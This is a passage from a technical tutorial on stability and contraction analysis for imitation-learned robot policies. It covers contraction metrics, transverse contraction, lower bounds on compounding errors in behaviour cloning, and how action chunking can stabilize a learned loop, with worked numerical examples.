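This is a milder version of the earlier loop, which had a 2 in the corner. Both eigenvalues are again 0.9, but the plain test fails because the Euclidean norm of J is about 1.53, which exceeds 1.

Now measure the second coordinate on a scale ten times as fine. In the language of metrics, M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100, and Θ has entries 1 and 10. The rescaled matrix ΘJΘ⁻¹ has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.9), and its norm is about 0.951. Every deviation therefore shrinks by at least 4.9% per step in the new measure, and the loop contracts. For errors of up to 0.01 that act directly on the state, a = 1, b = 100 and L_u = 1, so the deviation is at most

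10 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9514) ≈ 2.06.

A weight larger than ten would improve the rate by reducing the effect of the 1 in the corner, but it would also increase the overshoot constant. The table gives the limit for several weights.

| Weight on the second coordinate | Factor ρ | Overshoot √(b/a) | Limit on the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.530 | 1 | none |
| 6 | 0.987 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 10 | 2.06 |
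| 20 | 0.925 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 0.913 | 40 | 4.6 |

The best weight of this kind is about 10.5, but its limit is only slightly smaller than the limit for 10. In this table, a weight of 40 gives the fastest contraction, but its limit is more than twice as large.

The true worst-case deviation is about 1.0, half the proved limit. Much of the gap comes from the constant b, which is calculated as if every error acted entirely on the heavily weighted coordinate. If the errors could act only on the first coordinate, the same metric would limit the deviation to about 0.21. Tsukamoto and colleagues keep the rescaled size of the error, ‖Θd‖, until the last step of their derivation. Stopping before that step gives a tighter limit whenever we know which way the actions push.

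We can get a tighter limit here by bounding each coordinate separately. The second coordinate follows a scalar recursion with a = 0.9, so it stays within 0.1 when errors are at most 0.01. The first coordinate has the same factor, and its input is its own error plus the value of the second coordinate. That input is at most 0.11, so the first coordinate stays within 1.1, which is within about 10% of the true worst case. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove continuous-time limits of this kind for contracting systems in series.

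It also explains why the true figure is so large. A steady error of 0.01 in the second coordinate builds up to 0.1 there. The first coordinate then receives 0.1 at every step and builds it up to 1. The error grows a hundredfold even though every deviation in this loop eventually fades and the eigenvalues look safe. Showing that the loop is contracting therefore doesn't establish that it is safe. We also need to calculate the error bound from the metric and compare it with the available margin.

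### Other ways to measure length

The argument so far used squared lengths, but it also works for other norms. It then uses the logarithmic norm of J, which is the fastest rate at which J can lengthen any displacement. Unlike an ordinary norm, it can be negative. For Euclidean length, it is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, the number used in the plain test. If the logarithmic norm is at most −c at every state for some fixed norm, distances in that norm fall at least as fast as e^(−ct). Bullo, Coogan and colleagues derive this result in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*.

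The choice of norm can decide the outcome. Take the continuous-time Jacobian with rows (−4, 3) and (0, −0.5). Its Euclidean logarithmic norm is about +0.05, so the plain test narrowly fails. For the norm that takes the largest component of a vector, the logarithmic norm is easy to work out by hand: in each row, add the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries to the diagonal entry, and take the largest total. The totals are −1 and −0.5, so the loop contracts at a rate of 0.5. (A weighted Euclidean norm would also have worked, but we would have had to find the weights.)

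Another difficulty is that many neural policies use ReLU units, which have kinks where J does not exist. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) avoids derivatives by comparing each state with nearby states before and after one step. This discrete-time test requires only that the closed loop be continuous.

### Settling is not the same as contracting

Tsukamoto and colleagues use the following system to separate contraction from ordinary stability:

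dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,
dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂.

The cross terms cancel when we compute the rate of change of the squared length of x, so every run's distance from zero shrinks exactly as e^(−t). But two runs can still separate, as they did in the cubic system. If one starts at (0.01, 5) and another at (−0.01, 5), the gap between them grows while x₂ is above 1, because the factor −1 + x₂ is positive. By time 1.6 the gap has grown about elevenfold. For neighbouring runs that start at x₂ = 10, it grows by a factor of about 810 before it shrinks.

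The factor keeps growing with the starting height, so no single overshoot constant covers the whole plane. Therefore no metric with fixed limits a and b can satisfy the inequality everywhere. But the plain test succeeds near zero. On a disc of radius r, the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is r − 1, so the loop contracts at a rate of at least 0.5 on the disc of radius 0.5, and runs that start in that disc stay in it.

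Often we care only about convergence to one target trajectory. Partial contraction handles this case by treating some state-dependent coefficients as functions of time. The system above can be written as dx/dt = S(x)·x, where S has rows (−1, x₁) and (−x₁, −1). For a given run x(t), we define an auxiliary system dq/dt = S(x(t))·q. Its Jacobian with respect to q is S(x(t)), and the off-diagonal entries cancel in S + Sᵀ, so the auxiliary system contracts at rate 1. Both q = x(t) and q = 0 solve it, so they converge to each other and the run goes to zero. This does not establish that other pairs of trajectories in the original system contract at that rate.

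In a more useful example, Tsukamoto and colleagues apply partial contraction to a robot arm under a standard tracking controller. The arm's inertia matrix serves as the metric for the velocities, so there is no need to search for one. The matrix varies with the arm's pose because a stretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.

### Why the connecting curve must stay inside the region

Most metrics satisfy the inequality only on part of the state space. The bound on infinitesimal displacements then holds while the trajectory stays in that region. The bound on the finite distance between two trajectories also requires the whole curve connecting them to stay there.

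In the last section, the cubic system with a constant input of 1 became dx/dt = x − x³, and runs on opposite sides of zero separated. Its Jacobian is 1 − 3x², which is negative wherever |x| is above about 0.58. A run that starts at 0.7 settles at 1, and one that starts at −0.7 settles at −1. Both stay where the Jacobian is negative, but the gap between them grows from 1.4 to 2. This can happen because any curve between them has to cross the region around zero, where displacements grow.

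In this example the contracting set comes in two pieces, but the problem can also arise in a connected region. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, warns that keeping the two runs inside a box is not enough, because the points between them follow their own trajectories, which may leave the box even if the ends do not. It is sufficient for the region to be convex, so that the straight line between any two of its states lies inside it, and forward invariant, so that no run that starts inside ever leaves. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, do not include forward invariance in their definition of a contraction region. Their distance limit applies when the two runs, and a shortest curve between them under the metric, stay inside the region.

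Convergence is easier to prove with a constant metric. Bullo and colleagues show that if the region is convex and the norm is fixed, two trajectories that stay inside the region converge, even if trajectories starting between them leave it. At each moment, we can replace the curve connecting the two states with a straight line. The line lies inside the region because the region is convex, and it can't be longer than the curve because a straight line is the shortest path in a constant metric. In a varying metric, the line could be longer than the curve, and redrawing it might add back the length that the dynamics had removed. A varying metric can prove contraction where no constant one does, but we then have to check more about the region.

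Bullo and colleagues can tighten the test further if one of the two runs is known in advance. They bound the Jacobian while moving from the known state to the unknown one, one coordinate at a time. The coordinates not yet changed keep their known values, so fewer are uncertain at once. On a model of a robot arm, this gives a clearly smaller estimate of the set of states the arm could reach. The method is a natural fit for a disturbed policy that is supposed to follow a planned path.

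Action errors can also push the disturbed run out of the region, so the earlier condition on local bounds applies here too. (Proving the inequality at every state of a region is a numerical problem of its own.)

### Several goals

Global contraction rules out some sensible behaviour, such as having two equilibria in a loop whose rule does not change with time. If one trajectory started at each equilibrium, neither would move, so the distance between them would stay the same, but contraction would force it to zero. Tsukamoto and colleagues note that all trajectories of a globally contracting loop of this kind converge exponentially to a single equilibrium.

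A robot that puts a part in the closer of two trays will fail this test even though it works correctly, because somewhere between the trays a tiny displacement changes which one it chooses. A policy that can steer around either side of an obstacle has the same kind of dividing line between outcomes. Forcing the robot to use one tray could remove the line, but it would be strange to restrict a working robot just to obtain a certificate.

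It is better to claim contraction only in a region around each goal. For dx/dt = x − x³, the Jacobian is at most −0.47 on the interval from 0.7 to 1.3, and the loop pushes inward at both ends. The push is weaker at 0.7, where the inward rate is 0.357, so an action error smaller than that cannot drive the state out of the interval. With errors of up to 0.01 added to dx/dt, a disturbed run stays within 0.01/0.47, or about 0.021, of the undisturbed run from the same start. An error of −0.4, held for long enough, would carry the state to the other goal, and the regional certificate correctly does not cover it.

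It leaves the area near the dividing line uncovered. If the robot starts there, a small error can decide which tray it uses, and choosing a different metric won't change that. An outside command that selects the tray would remove the ambiguity, because the loop could then have one goal for each command and contract toward it from any starting point.

### Walking cycles

Walking and other repeated motions conflict with global contraction in another way. Suppose two copies of the same robot walk with the same gait, one a tenth of a second ahead. Both follow the cycle perfectly, but the one behind never catches up. Manchester and Slotine start from the observation that if the rule does not depend on time, a periodic motion can't attract a neighbour that differs from it only in phase.

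The variational equation gives the same result. If x(t) is a solution, then so is x(t + h), and for small h the displacement between the two is h·f(x(t)), which points along the motion. After one full cycle the displacement returns to its original size, so no metric can make it shrink permanently.

Manchester and Slotine therefore apply the metric inequality only to displacements perpendicular to the direction of motion f(x), meaning those with δxᵀM(x)f(x) = 0. They call this condition transverse contraction. A displacement along the motion does not need to shrink, because we can remove it by making one run slightly faster or slower. If the condition holds, any two runs converge after this timing adjustment.

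They prove that if the condition holds on a bounded, closed and connected region, and every run that starts there stays strictly inside it, then all those runs converge to a unique cycle. The proof uses a flat slice across the flow. Runs that start on the slice near the limiting motion return to the slice, and any two of them are closer together when they return than when they started. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one point on the slice returns to itself, and the cycle passes through that point. The cycle may be a single resting state, because every contracting system is also transversely contracting. The proof doesn't require knowing where the cycle is, which helps when model uncertainty shifts it.

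A simple example uses polar coordinates, with r as the distance from the centre and θ as the angle:

dr/dt = r − r³, dθ/dt = 1.

Every run that starts away from the centre approaches the circle r = 1 and goes around it at constant speed. Differences in θ never change, while differences in r shrink at a rate of at least 0.47 between r = 0.7 and r = 1.3, as in the example with two goals.

If action errors of up to 0.01 are added to both equations, the radius stays within about 0.021 of what it would have been. But a constant error of 0.01 in the second equation moves the disturbed run ahead of the undisturbed one by 0.01 radians per unit of time, and nothing in the loop corrects this drift. After about 314 units of time, the two runs are on opposite sides of the circle and the deviation is 2. So transverse contraction keeps a walking robot close to its gait, but it does not bound the deviation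 at a given moment by a multiple of the error. This hardly matters for a robot crossing an empty field, but a robot that has to hand a box to another robot at the right moment also needs its phase controlled.

Semicontraction, which *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* examines, also drops the shrinking requirement in some directions. It assigns zero length to displacements in those directions and requires only the others to shrink. For example, a lane-keeping policy corrects a car's sideways drift but lets the distance travelled vary.

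Trajectories can also converge in phase if the loop depends on a clock. For example, dx/dt = −x + cos t contracts at rate 1 over the whole line, so all its trajectories converge to the same oscillation with the same phase. The argument about cycles does not apply here, because the rule depends on time and a time-shifted copy of a solution is no longer a solution. A walking robot that times its steps by a clock can likewise be contracting in the full sense if its policy corrects early or late steps.

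## Must the expert, the uncontrolled system or the learned policy be stable?

An ISS bound or a contraction metric always belongs to one particular loop. When a robot learns by behaviour cloning there are three loops to consider, and stability in one doesn't carry over to the others:

- The open loop f(x, u) is stable if two runs with the same sequence of actions converge.
- The expert's loop f(x, π*(x) + d) has the demonstrator's policy π* inside it.
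- The learned loop f(x, π̂(x) + d) has the trained policy π̂ inside it.

Here "stable" means exponential incremental ISS, with an overshoot constant C and a decay factor ρ.

There are often good reasons to believe that the open loop and the expert's loop are stable. Many robot policies output a desired position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* points out that this makes the system the policy acts on stable, because the "open loop" now runs from position commands to states. In the expert's loop, a human demonstrator who sees the arm drifting will correct it. Neither fact shows whether the loop will be stable when the robot runs the learned policy.

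### Which run counts as the disturbed one

Start the expert and the learned policy at the same state, and call their runs x* and x̂. At each state on its run, the expert executes π*(x*), whereas the learned policy would have chosen π̂(x*). The expert's run is therefore a run of the learned loop with action errors π*(x*) − π̂(x*). If the learned loop is stable, the exponential bound gives

‖x̂(t) − x*(t)‖ ≤ C·ε/(1 − ρ),

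where ε is the largest mismatch at states the expert visited. Recorded demonstrations let us estimate that mismatch directly.

We can also treat the learned run as a run of the expert's loop with action errors π̂(x̂) − π*(x̂). If the expert's loop is stable, the same formula holds with the expert's constants, but ε is now the largest action error at states the learner reaches, where nobody recorded the expert.

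Simchowitz and colleagues turn the favourable version into a bound on cost. Their cost adds up over the H steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and a small change in state or action changes that cost by at most the size of the change. The execution error is the learned policy's expected total cost minus the expert's. The error on expert data is the expected action mismatch at the expert's states, also summed over the steps. If the learned loop is stable and π̂ has Lipschitz constant L, then

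execution error ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × error on expert data.

To see why, let the expert act for the first h steps and the learned policy for the rest. This gives the learned policy's run when h = 0 and the expert's run when h = H. Raising h by one changes a single action, at a state on the expert's run, by some amount m, which changes the cost of that step by at most m. The learned policy controls both versions from then on, so the gaps between their states add up to at most C·m/(1 − ρ), and the gaps between their actions to at most L times that. The total change in cost is therefore at most m + (1 + L)·C·m/(1 − ρ). Since C/(1 − ρ) is at least 1, this is no more than (2 + L)·C·m/(1 − ρ), and adding up all H swaps gives the lemma.

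With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L = 5, the factor is 140. If the actions are off by 0.001 on average, the extra cost is at most 0.14 per step, a loose bound that holds whether the task lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

### Two systems and one set of demonstrations

A policy that imitates a stable expert in a stable system can still produce an unstable loop. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a pair of linear systems, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t), each with its own expert u = K·x. The matrices depend on a parameter μ, and at μ = 0.4 they are as follows.

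| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics A | rows (1.4, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.2) | rows (−0.9, 0.6) and (0, 0.2) |
| Expert K | rows (−1.4, −0.6) and (0.6, 0) | rows (0.9, −0.6) and (0, 0) |

Both open loops are stable. The matrix A₂ has zeros below its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, −0.9 and 0.2. The eigenvalues of A₁ solve λ² − 1.6λ + 0.64 = (λ − 0.8)² = 0, so both are 0.8. Both matrices therefore have a spectral radius below 1, which is enough for exponential incremental ISS when the matrix is constant. In system 1, a deviation of 1 in the first coordinate still grows to about 2.05 before it fades.

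The expert's closed loop is also stable, and it is the same in both systems. A + K has rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.2), so the expert removes any deviation in the first coordinate in one step and shrinks any deviation in the second by 80% each step.

Now suppose every demonstration starts on the second axis, at a state (0, s). Without any action, both systems would move to (0.6s, 0.2s). Each system's expert applies the action (−0.6s, 0), so the next state is (0, 0.2s), which is back on the axis. The recorded states and actions are the same in both systems, so more or longer demonstrations can't show which system the robot is in.

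Take a linear policy that matches these demonstrations. It must choose (−0.6s, 0) at (0, s), which fixes the second column of its matrix. The first column is free, because the first coordinate is zero in all the data. Call its entries a and b. The learned loop then has

- rows (1.4 + a, 0) and (b − 0.6, 0.2) in system 1, and
- rows (a − 0.9, 0) and (b, 0.2) in system 2.

The first coordinate now follows its own scalar loop, with factor 1.4 + a in system 1 and a − 0.9 in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges don't overlap. The two factors always differ by 2.3, so at least one of them has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives a factor of 1.15 in system 1 and −1.15 in system 2. At that rate, a deviation grows about 1,080-fold over 50 steps, so one of 0.001 ends up larger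 than 1.

| Policy in the loop | Spectral radius, system 1 | Spectral radius, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (open loop) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The system's own expert | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The other system's expert | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Best policy that matches the data | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Simchowitz and colleagues state a slightly weaker growth factor, 1 + μ/4, or 1.1 here. The calculation above gives 1 + 3μ/8.

The policy u = 0 would keep both systems stable, but it is wrong by 0.6s at every state (0, s), so it fails as an imitation. A linear policy can match the demonstrations or keep both systems stable, but it can't do both.

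### Why a stable expert is not enough

In this example, the expert's closed loop removes a deviation in the first coordinate within one step, but it doesn't absorb the learner's errors.

Suppose the robot is in system 1, the learned policy has a = −0.25, and the first coordinate is off by e. The expert would respond with −1.4e, but the learned policy responds with −0.25e, so its action error is 1.15e. The expert's loop removes the old deviation e, but the action error adds a new deviation of 1.15e. At the next step, the action error grows by the same factor of 1.15. ISS guarantees a bounded deviation for bounded action errors, but these errors are unbounded because they grow with the deviation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* gives the same reason why a stable expert doesn't rule out compounding errors.

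A stable expert does help if the imitation is accurate throughout a tube around the expert's run. Simchowitz and colleagues restate an earlier lemma, by which the learner stays within distance r of the run if the mismatch is at most r·(1 − ρ)/C at every state within that distance. The limit on errors is the same as for a local bound. The proof is by induction. If the learner has stayed in the tube so far, its errors have stayed within the limit, so the expert's stability keeps the next state in the tube too.

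Accuracy throughout the tube is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on the run. In the paired example, the expert's loop has C = 1 and ρ = 0.2, so the lemma allows a mismatch of up to 0.8r in a tube of radius r. At a distance r along the first coordinate, the compromise policy's mismatch is at least 1.15r, so the condition fails for every tube, however narrow, even though the policy fits the demonstrations perfectly.

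The same difference between the expert's states and the learner's also matters in learned control of a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), behaviour cloning is exponentially unstable because training on the expert's trajectory does not control errors in the unstable directions. If the training loss instead covers the states the learner reaches, and the controller is Lipschitz, errors grow only polynomially.

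### What the learner would have to know

In the paired example, the difficulty disappears once we know which system we have. We could choose a = −1.4 for system 1 and a = 0.9 for system 2. More generally, if the dynamics are known and the expert stabilizes them, we can restrict the search to policies that also stabilize them, and the lemma on execution error then applies. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search may be computationally inefficient, but it avoids compounding errors.

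Their negative results therefore depend on the learner not knowing f. An expert chooses actions that stabilize the actual system, and has no reason to choose ones that would also stabilize every other system consistent with the recordings. A single extra observation can be enough to distinguish the systems. If someone placed the state at (1, 0) and applied no action, the first coordinate would move to 1.4 in system 1 and to −0.9 in system 2. The expert never provides this observation, because a competent expert has no reason to leave the axis.

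The gap metric, a related tool from control theory, measures how far two systems can differ and still be stabilized by the same controller. By that standard the pair poses no problem, because u = 0 stabilizes both systems. The problem arises only because the controller must also match the expert on the axis.

### The lower bounds

The paired example does not explain where the first deviation comes from. A linear policy can copy linear demonstrations exactly, and if it starts on the axis, it stays there. To force an initial error, Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of starting states where the expert's action follows an unknown nonlinear function. From there, the expert lands exactly on its target, while the learner misses slightly in the direction that the demonstrations never cover. After that, the paired linear example applies.

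The size of the miss depends on the number of demonstrations, n. It is of order ε_n = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of inputs to the unknown function and s describes how smooth it is. Some learner can get its error on expert data down to this order. The main theorem says that for any learning algorithm that returns "simple" policies, some system in the family gives an execution error of at least

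constant × min(1.05^H·ε_n, 1/(M·L²)).

A simple policy meets three conditions:

- It chooses its action from the current state alone, without memory or a clock.
- Its average action is a smooth function of the state, with Lipschitz constant L and second derivatives of at most M.
- If it adds random noise, the noise has the same distribution at every state.

The uncontrolled system and the system under the expert's control are both exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable throughout the family, with constants that do not depend on the number of steps H. When H is 100, 1.05^H is about 131. If s/k is 1/2, offsetting that factor takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

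The theorem applies however the learner uses the data, including reinforcement learning from the recorded data and methods that infer the expert's goal, as long as the learner doesn't interact further with the system. Knowing the cost function doesn't help, and neither do longer demonstrations. A companion theorem shows that the large errors occur with a probability that doesn't shrink as H grows, so they aren't confined to a few unusual runs.

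The conditions on the policy matter, though. With a clock, the policy in the paired example could alternate between a = −1.4 and a = 0.9. In system 1 the first step removes the deviation, while in system 2 the first step multiplies it by −2.3 and the second removes it. This policy matches every demonstration and works in both systems, although at any single moment it would be wrong for one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of the three conditions can defeat their construction. This is some evidence for more complicated policies, such as those that use action chunking, but it doesn't prove that such policies are safe elsewhere. They also prove exponential growth for a broad class of policies whose noise depends on the state, but only up to a lower ceiling and for a measure that gives more weight to rare large costs.

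If the open loop may be unstable, the execution error is at least a constant times min(2^H·ε_n, 1) for some system in the family, even though the expert's closed loop is stable. This holds whatever the learner does, even if its policy uses memory, randomness or abrupt switches. The proof uses systems that enlarge the state at each step and rotate it in an unknown direction. In a high-dimensional space, an action chosen without knowing the rotation is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the new state, so it cancels hardly any of the growth. The theorem therefore requires H ≤ ½·e^(d/8), where d is the dimension of the state. For H = 50 steps, that means at least 37 dimensions. Only different data can avoid this bound, for example data from an expert whose actions include added noise.

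Both theorems concern the worst system in a family, so the growth rates of 1.05 and 2 need not apply to an ordinary robot. But the theorems do rule out any general guarantee that a robot will stay on course whenever the system and the expert are stable and the training error is small.

### When training makes the loop worse

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on their construction, with a four-dimensional state, μ = 1/8 and 8,192 demonstrations. The expert keeps the first coordinate at zero, so they measured how far it moved from zero under the learned policy over 32 steps. During a single run of ordinary behaviour cloning, the loss on held-out expert data fell while this rollout error rose. Random actions did worse than the trained policies at first. Their errors stopped accumulating because the open loop is stable, and over longer runs they did better than every trained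 policy.

The two-dimensional example suggests how this can happen. In system 1, the first coordinate would grow by 40% per step on its own, and the open loop is stable only because of how the two coordinates affect each other. The expert's action on the axis cancels the effect of the second coordinate on the first. The closed loop stays stable because the expert also applies a strong correction, −1.4 times the first coordinate, but the demonstrations never show this correction.

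Suppose the policy has learned a share s of the expert's reaction to the second coordinate and nothing else. The largest eigenvalue of the learned loop in system 1 is then 0.8 + 0.6√s.

| Share of the reaction learned | Action mismatch at (0, 1) | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 11% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.40 |

The loop is stable with the untrained policy. It becomes unstable once the policy has learned about a ninth of the reaction, and every further improvement on the expert's data makes it more unstable. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is therefore the most unstable policy in the table.

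This system was designed to cause trouble. The simulated manipulation tasks that Goyal studied are more ordinary, and they give partial evidence of how often trained policies have a stable loop. For the tasks with a trained policy, he also injected a small action error and then let the policy choose a new action at every step. The error clearly shrank at only 3 to 88 states per task, compared with hundreds where it did not. Where an error grew in open loop, it almost never clearly shrank when the policy could respond.

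But most of the remaining states were inconclusive, and the test is strict. An error counts as clearly shrinking only if the fitted rate would at least halve it over 24 steps. A loop with ρ = 0.98 would reduce it to about 62% in that time and count as inconclusive, even though its lasting deviation is bounded. So these measurements don't show that the learned loops are unstable, but they give little reason to assume that a policy has learned the expert's stability along with the expert's actions.

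### Why discrete actions are different

Much of the older theory of imitation is more optimistic because it covers agents that choose from a finite list of actions, such as moves in a board game or words in a text. Such an agent can match the expert exactly. If it errs with probability p at each of the expert's states, its run is identical to the expert's until the first mistake. The chance of any mistake in H steps is at most H·p, and a mistake adds at most H to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most H²·p. With H = 100 and p = 0.0001, this bound is 1, compared with a maximum possible extra cost of 100. Simchowitz and colleagues trace this argument to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. It requires no stability because the bound already includes the maximum cost after the first mistake.

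*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a still better result for training with the logarithmic loss, which rewards a policy for giving high probability to the expert's actions. It bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the whole trajectories of the learner and the expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon H doesn't appear in this bound. For a deterministic expert, Cao and Xie summarize the consequence as a lost reward of order H·log|Π|/n, which grows with H only because the total reward does.

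With continuous actions, the chance that a learner matches the expert's action exactly is usually zero. Simchowitz and colleagues consider learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. From n exact samples, a learner can learn it to within about 1/n on average. But in the worst case the learned value is wrong almost everywhere, so p is 1 and the bound H²·p is useless. Every step then contains a small error, and the outcome depends on whether the closed loop shrinks or amplifies these errors.

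Rounding the actions to a finite list makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can then compound exponentially. Cao and Xie prove that its effect grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable along the expert's runs and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. This smoothness means that a small change of state barely changes the probabilities of the actions, ignoring differences between actions that are too small to matter. Cao and Xie also show that an ordinary Lipschitz condition is not enough, because errors can still compound exponentially when a Lipschitz policy imitates a Lipschitz expert.

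## What keeps imitation errors bounded when the learned loop cannot be certified?

The lower bounds in the last section show that when the dynamics are unknown, guaranteeing bounded imitation errors requires stronger assumptions, a different kind of policy or different data.

### Earlier guarantees and what they required

In *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) studied how the stability of the expert's loop affects the number of demonstrations a learner needs. They assumed known dynamics and let the learner choose only policies that meet the same stability condition as the expert. This condition, incremental gain stability, bounds the sum of the deviations between two runs in terms of the sum of the input differences. Deviations below 1 are raised to a power a ≥ 1 before they are summed, so a larger a limits small deviations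 less. Contracting loops have a = 1.

One of their example systems has a = 2. Its pull toward zero fades with the square of the distance, so a constant error of 0.01 leaves a lasting deviation of about 0.105. To keep the total imitation loss below τ, behaviour cloning needs on the order of

q·H^(2a(1−1/a²))/τ^(2a)

demonstrations, where q is the effective number of policy parameters. For a = 1 this is q/τ², whatever the length of the task. For a = 2 it is q·H³/τ⁴, so a task twice as long needs eight times as many demonstrations. But to enforce the stability condition, we would have to certify the learned loop.

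TaSIL (Taylor series imitation learning; Pfrommer and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the expert's loop is stable. It trains the policy to match the expert's derivatives as well as the expert's actions. The tube condition from the last section explains why this helps. Suppose that on the expert's run the actions differ by at most m and the derivatives by at most g, and that both policies have second derivatives of at most M. At a distance r from the run, the mismatch is then at most m + g·r + M·r². The learner stays in the tube if this bound is no more than r·(1 − ρ)/C. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9, M = 1 and g = 0.01, a tube of radius 0.02 allows m up to 0.0004. Block and colleagues point out that the method needs the expert's gradients, which a human demonstrator can't supply.

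Block and colleagues need neither gradients nor a stable expert. Their policy outputs short sequences of the local feedback controllers described earlier instead of raw actions. Someone has to provide the controllers for the training data, by hand or by computing them from a differentiable simulator. During training, Block and colleagues add noise to the recorded states but leave the actions unchanged. During execution, they add the same kind of noise to the states the policy reads. The probabilities of different actions then change gradually from state to state, even if demonstrators pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

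The chance of the two runs differing by at least r at some step is provably at most a constant times H·r + W/r². Here H is the number of steps, and W is the sum over all steps of the Wasserstein distance between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. The bound is polynomial in H, but it is useful only when W is very small. Ignoring the constant, a task of 100 steps with r = 0.001 needs W ≤ 10⁻⁷ for each term to be at most 0.1. In a simulated quadrotor, a policy that learned controllers from one demonstration with added noise did better on average than one that learned raw actions from ten demonstrations without noise, though its results varied widely.

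### Why executing a chunk can stabilize the loop

With action chunking, a policy reads the state once, predicts the next ℓ actions and executes them before it reads the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that chunking can stabilize a learned loop if the open loop is stable. By contrast, control engineers usually advise against long stretches of open-loop control, because nothing corrects a disturbance in the meantime.

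The proof pairs the policy π̂ with an internal model f̂ of the dynamics, and together they simulate a closed loop to compute each chunk of actions. π̂ chooses an action for the current state, f̂ predicts the next state, π̂ chooses an action for that state, and so on. The proof assumes that π̂ has Lipschitz constant L and that both the real open loop and the simulated closed loop are exponentially incrementally ISS, with constants C and ρ, but f̂ doesn't have to resemble the real system.

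Suppose two runs are a distance r apart when a chunk begins.

1. If both runs executed the same actions, the open loop would reduce the gap to at most C·ρ^ℓ·r by the end of the chunk.
2. The actions differ, because the policy read different states. But the simulated runs converge, so the actions at step s of the chunk, counting from zero, differ by at most L·C·ρ^s·r.
3. The real open loop then damps the effect of that difference for the rest of the chunk, by a factor of C·ρ^(ℓ−1−s). The product is L·C²·ρ^(ℓ−1)·r for every s, so the ℓ differences contribute at most ℓ times this amount.

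The gap at the end of the chunk is therefore at most

(C·ρ^ℓ + L·C²·ℓ·ρ^(ℓ−1))·r.

For long chunks, ρ^(ℓ−1) shrinks faster than ℓ grows, and the bracket falls below 1. With C = 2, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, this happens at ℓ = 21. Raising C to 20 makes the main term a hundred times larger, but the required length only rises to 45. The paper's condition is accordingly logarithmic:

ℓ > log(polynomial in L and C)/log(1/ρ).

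Slower decay requires a longer chunk. With C = 2 again and ρ = 0.9, the bracket first falls below 1 at ℓ = 52. A chunk that meets the paper's condition gives the loop a decay factor of √ρ per step.

Once the chunked loop is stable, we can treat the expert's run as a disturbed run of that loop, as in the last section. The total squared state deviation is then at most (C̃/(1 − ρ̃))² times the total squared action mismatch on expert data, where C̃ and ρ̃ are the chunked loop's constants. This factor doesn't depend on H. The lower bound for simple policies doesn't apply here, because a policy partway through a chunk acts on remembered information.

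### The paired systems again

In the two linear systems from the last section, for example, the compromise policy matched the demonstrations but multiplied a deviation in the first coordinate by 1.15 in system 1 and by −1.15 in system 2. If we give this policy an internal model in which its first action completely removes any such deviation, the model will be wrong about both systems. But it will correctly predict the demonstrations, so the chunked policy will still match them.

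| Chunk length | Size of factor per chunk, system 1 | Size of factor per chunk, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Chunks of seven or more actions shrink the deviation in both systems. In system 1, chunks of eight reduce it to about 37% of its original size after 48 steps, while choosing a new action at every step makes it grow about 820-fold. The policy's reaction to the deviation is harmful, and chunking gives the open-loop dynamics time to damp the effect before the policy reacts again.

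The guarantee requires the policy to execute the chunk it predicts, so it doesn't cover policies that re-plan at every step, however far ahead they predict. If a policy predicts eight actions, executes only the first and then reads the state again, it takes the same actions as the one-step policy, and the factor returns to 1.15.

The assumption of a stable open loop is less secure. Low-level position control stabilizes the arm, but the objects it handles may be only marginally stable, according to the same paper's project page. If the gripper pushes a cup a centimetre aside, the cup stays there, so ρ is 1 for its position, but the theorem needs ρ below 1. In Goyal's measurements on the simulated lifting task, open-loop errors clearly shrank at almost no states, which also suggests that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to such tasks.

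### Chunk lengths on a simulated robot arm

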